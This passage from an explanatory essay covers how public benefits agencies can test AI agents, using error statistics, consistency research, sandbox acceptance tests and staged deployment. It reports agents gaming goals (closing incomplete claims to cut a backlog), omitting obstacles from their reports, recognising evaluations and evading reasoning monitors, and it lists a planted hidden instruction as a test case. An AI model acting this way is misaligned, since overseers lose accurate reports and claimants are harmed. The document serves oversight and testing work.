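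A real agent that gets 98% of steps right on average can do better or worse than 55%, depending on where its errors fall and whether it notices them.

| How the errors occur | Cases with no lasting error |
|---|---|
| At random, and nobody repairs them | 55% |
| At random, but the agent repairs nine in ten | 94% |
| All in one tenth of cases, where the agent gets 80% of steps right | 90% |
| All at one step that every case includes | 40% |

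An agent that checks its own work can do far better than the simple formula suggests, which is one reason today's agents can finish long tasks. The share of correct cases can also be higher when errors are concentrated in fewer cases, but the people whose cases go wrong may have something in common. They could be people who changed their names, or people like Kevin Grifka, whose wages covered only part of a quarter. An agency could truthfully report 90% success even if the agent got almost all of those people's cases wrong.

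The last row describes an agent that is perfect at 29 steps but succeeds only 40% of the time at the remaining one, perhaps matching a pay slip to the right employer. A vendor could still advertise 98% accuracy. The buyer should ask what share of whole cases the agent finishes correctly, and at which steps the others fail.

An agent's mistakes can also take effect before anyone sees them. In Illinois, a wrong score stayed on a screen until a caseworker read it, but an agent might already have stopped a payment and sent the letter. In an example from the cyber agencies, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. A benefits agent told to reduce a backlog could similarly close claims that were only missing a document, and the agency might take the smaller backlog as proof that the agent worked.

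### Runs and versions that differ

An agent may also handle the same case differently on different days. Language models produce text with some randomness, and small differences early in a task can lead to different actions later. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 191 tasks, which included web research and simulated airline customer service. The researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness where they could, but the results still varied.

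They score consistency by averaging this quantity over all the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent's consistency score is 1 on a task it completes in all five runs and 0.36 on a task it completes in four. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a buyer needs the success rate as well. Consistency was low to modest for every model. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only a little more reliable overall. Overall reliability includes consistency, how well models cope with changed conditions, and how well they judge their own chances of success. The newest model in the study came out in mid-2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

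Inconsistency matters more to a benefits office than to most users, because two people with identical circumstances could get different decisions. The models coped well with technical faults such as a system timing out, but some still did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the same request. Claimants describe losing a job in many ways, and some write in a second language.

Vendors update their models every few months, so an agency may end up using a different version from the one it tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares the new models with the previous version. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agency that had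 carefully tested the older model could have accepted the update as an improvement without noticing that its agent had become less likely to report a missing pay slip.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the product built around it, so an agency has to test the whole product.

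### Demonstrations and the agent's own reports

A vendor's demonstration usually shows one successful run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers tested a strong agent that operates a computer by itself, running it ten times on each task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. The agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the roughly 42% of tasks in between, so a vendor who rehearsed enough could still show a perfect run of any of them.

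The Remote Labor Index shows both how fast agents are improving and how little a few good examples reveal. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. During 2026 the figure rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November to 41.3% with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models scored about 21%.

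An official who dismissed agents after a disappointing trial in 2025 should look again. But an agent that succeeds on 41% of freelance projects still fails on most of them, and its vendor can choose only successes for a brochure. If the buyer picks three projects at random instead, the chance that the agent succeeds on all three is about 7%. Benefit claims also have stricter rules than freelance projects and leave less room for judgement, so an agent could do much better or much worse on them.

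The agent's own report is weak evidence too. OpenAI's finding about unmentioned obstacles suggests that an agent may report a claim as finished even if it couldn't open a document. Supervisors who judge the agent by its summaries will see a high completion rate and miss some failures. The cyber agencies advise keeping agents from writing to the logs that record their actions, so that an agent can't alter the evidence.

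Some models also seem to recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The cyber agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation. A failed test still counts against an agent, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for PredPol's forecasts, which couldn't have depended on whether anyone was checking.

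### An acceptance test for a benefits agent

An agency can deal with most of these problems by building a sandbox, a closed copy of its systems where the agent can act without affecting anyone. The sandbox should contain realistic claims, letters and wage records and accept the agent's changes as the real system would.

The simulated copy should also have no live connections to outside systems. If staff leave one open by mistake, the agent would act on real systems, even if its instructions said that it was in a simulation.

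A benefits system copied into a sandbox for testing could send real people letters about made-up debts if its email account still worked. Before the test, IT staff should try to reach the internet, the payment system and the mail server from inside the sandbox, and confirm that they can't. Telling the agent that its surroundings are fake does not protect anyone and may change how the agent behaves.

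The agency then needs test cases with known answers, say 200 of them. Most should resemble its ordinary work, but some should contain deliberate problems:

- Two claimants have the same name and date of birth.
- A worker's wages cover only part of a quarter.
- The employer and the claimant disagree about why the job ended, so the agent should pass the case to a person.
- A letter contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to approve the claim.
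- The records system stops responding halfway through an update.

Caseworkers should write down beforehand how the records should look at the end of each case. Two of them should do this separately, because answer keys are often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in an existing benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. At half an hour per case each, the two caseworkers would need about 200 hours in total.

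The agency should run every case at least five times, varying the wording of the letters, and score each run by comparing the final records with the answer key field by field. The agent passes if it changed everything it should have and nothing else. Software can do this comparison, so 1,000 runs take little more staff time than 200. The agency should also count how often the agent reported success when the records were wrong.

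The acceptance threshold should count harmful errors separately from minor ones. An agency might require that the agent get at least 190 of the 200 cases right in all five runs and never wrongly stop a payment. Even if it never wrongly stopped one in the test, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule. At 10,000 cases a month, that would mean wrongly stopping payments to 150 people each month. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce this limit much, because it reveals little about kinds of cases that the 200 don't include. Staff should work through the same cases too, so that the agency can see whether the agent does better or worse than they do.

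An agent that passes shouldn't get full access at once. The cyber agencies recommend widening an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing them again if it fails. For a benefits agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the agency checks before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sandbox | Change copied or invented records | Final records in repeated runs |
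| 2. Silent trial on live cases | Read records and note what it would do | Whether staff, who can't see its notes, reach the same result |
| 3. Proposals | Prepare changes for staff to approve | How often staff correct them |
| 4. Reversible actions | Update an address or request a document | A random sample of finished cases each month |

At every stage, a person would decide whether to stop a payment or accuse someone of fraud. Using live cases also helps because models can recognise tests. If the agent makes many more mistakes in the monthly samples than it did in the sandbox, either the sandbox was too easy or the agent behaved differently there. Both are reasons to go back a stage.

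After every update, the agency should retest the agent in the sandbox before the new version works on live records. This takes little work, because the agency already has the test cases and the answers. It should replace some of the cases each time and never give the vendor the full set, because the vendor could tune the agent to pass them. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends written commitments about model changes and procedures for returning to an earlier version. If the vendor plans to retire the old version, the contract should give the agency enough notice to finish testing the new one. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) also advises, in a July 2026 handout, tying payments to functions that have passed a test, which gives the vendor a reason to cooperate.

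Small agencies could share a sandbox for checking vendors' claims before full deployment. Chile's national digital agency built an internal one for this purpose, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, but the announcement gives no results. Chile had already tested its rules for buying AI in two real purchases, a fraud model for the national health fund and a tool for judging the quality of outsourced legal services. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that many potential vendors there, including large ones, didn't know the ethical requirements they would have to meet. Governments that want vendors to accept sandbox tests may have to explain the tests long before bidding starts.

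### The case for moving faster

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would have agents do the work and then report back. The agents would have minimal access, and would run without a person only at an agency that manages risk well, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer between its internal systems and the outside.

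Rojas is right that reviewing every case takes a lot of staff time. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of 10,000 cases a month, that takes about 1,670 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. Checking a random sample of 400 takes 67 hours and still shows whether the error rate is rising. For actions the agency can easily reverse, sampling is probably the better use of staff.

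But Rojas's conditions mostly concern security. They limit which systems an agent can reach, and an agent that stays within those limits can still enter the wrong income on the right claim. Relying on agents to report back is also risky because they may leave out what went wrong. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, instead favoured keeping a human involved, and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is "still responsible for the consequences".

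Delay hurts people too. When Michigan's unemployment agency was leaving most of its calls unanswered, an agent that could look up a claim and explain its status, but not change anything, might have helped thousands of people. The Open Contracting Partnership's guide criticises slow approval of low-risk projects as well as careless buying. Because agents improve quickly, an agency that takes two years to buy one can end up with a product that is long out of date.

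Agencies can solve that last problem by making the tests quick. An agency that has already built a sandbox and written its test cases can try a new agent within days. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said AI had helped the institute reach the point of failure in days instead of months, which is useful as long as the failures happen in a sandbox. Australia's digital agency similarly learned from its own work that low-risk internal uses bring savings and teach staff about the technology. The cyber agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Dropping an unnecessary task is cheaper and leaves no agent to test.
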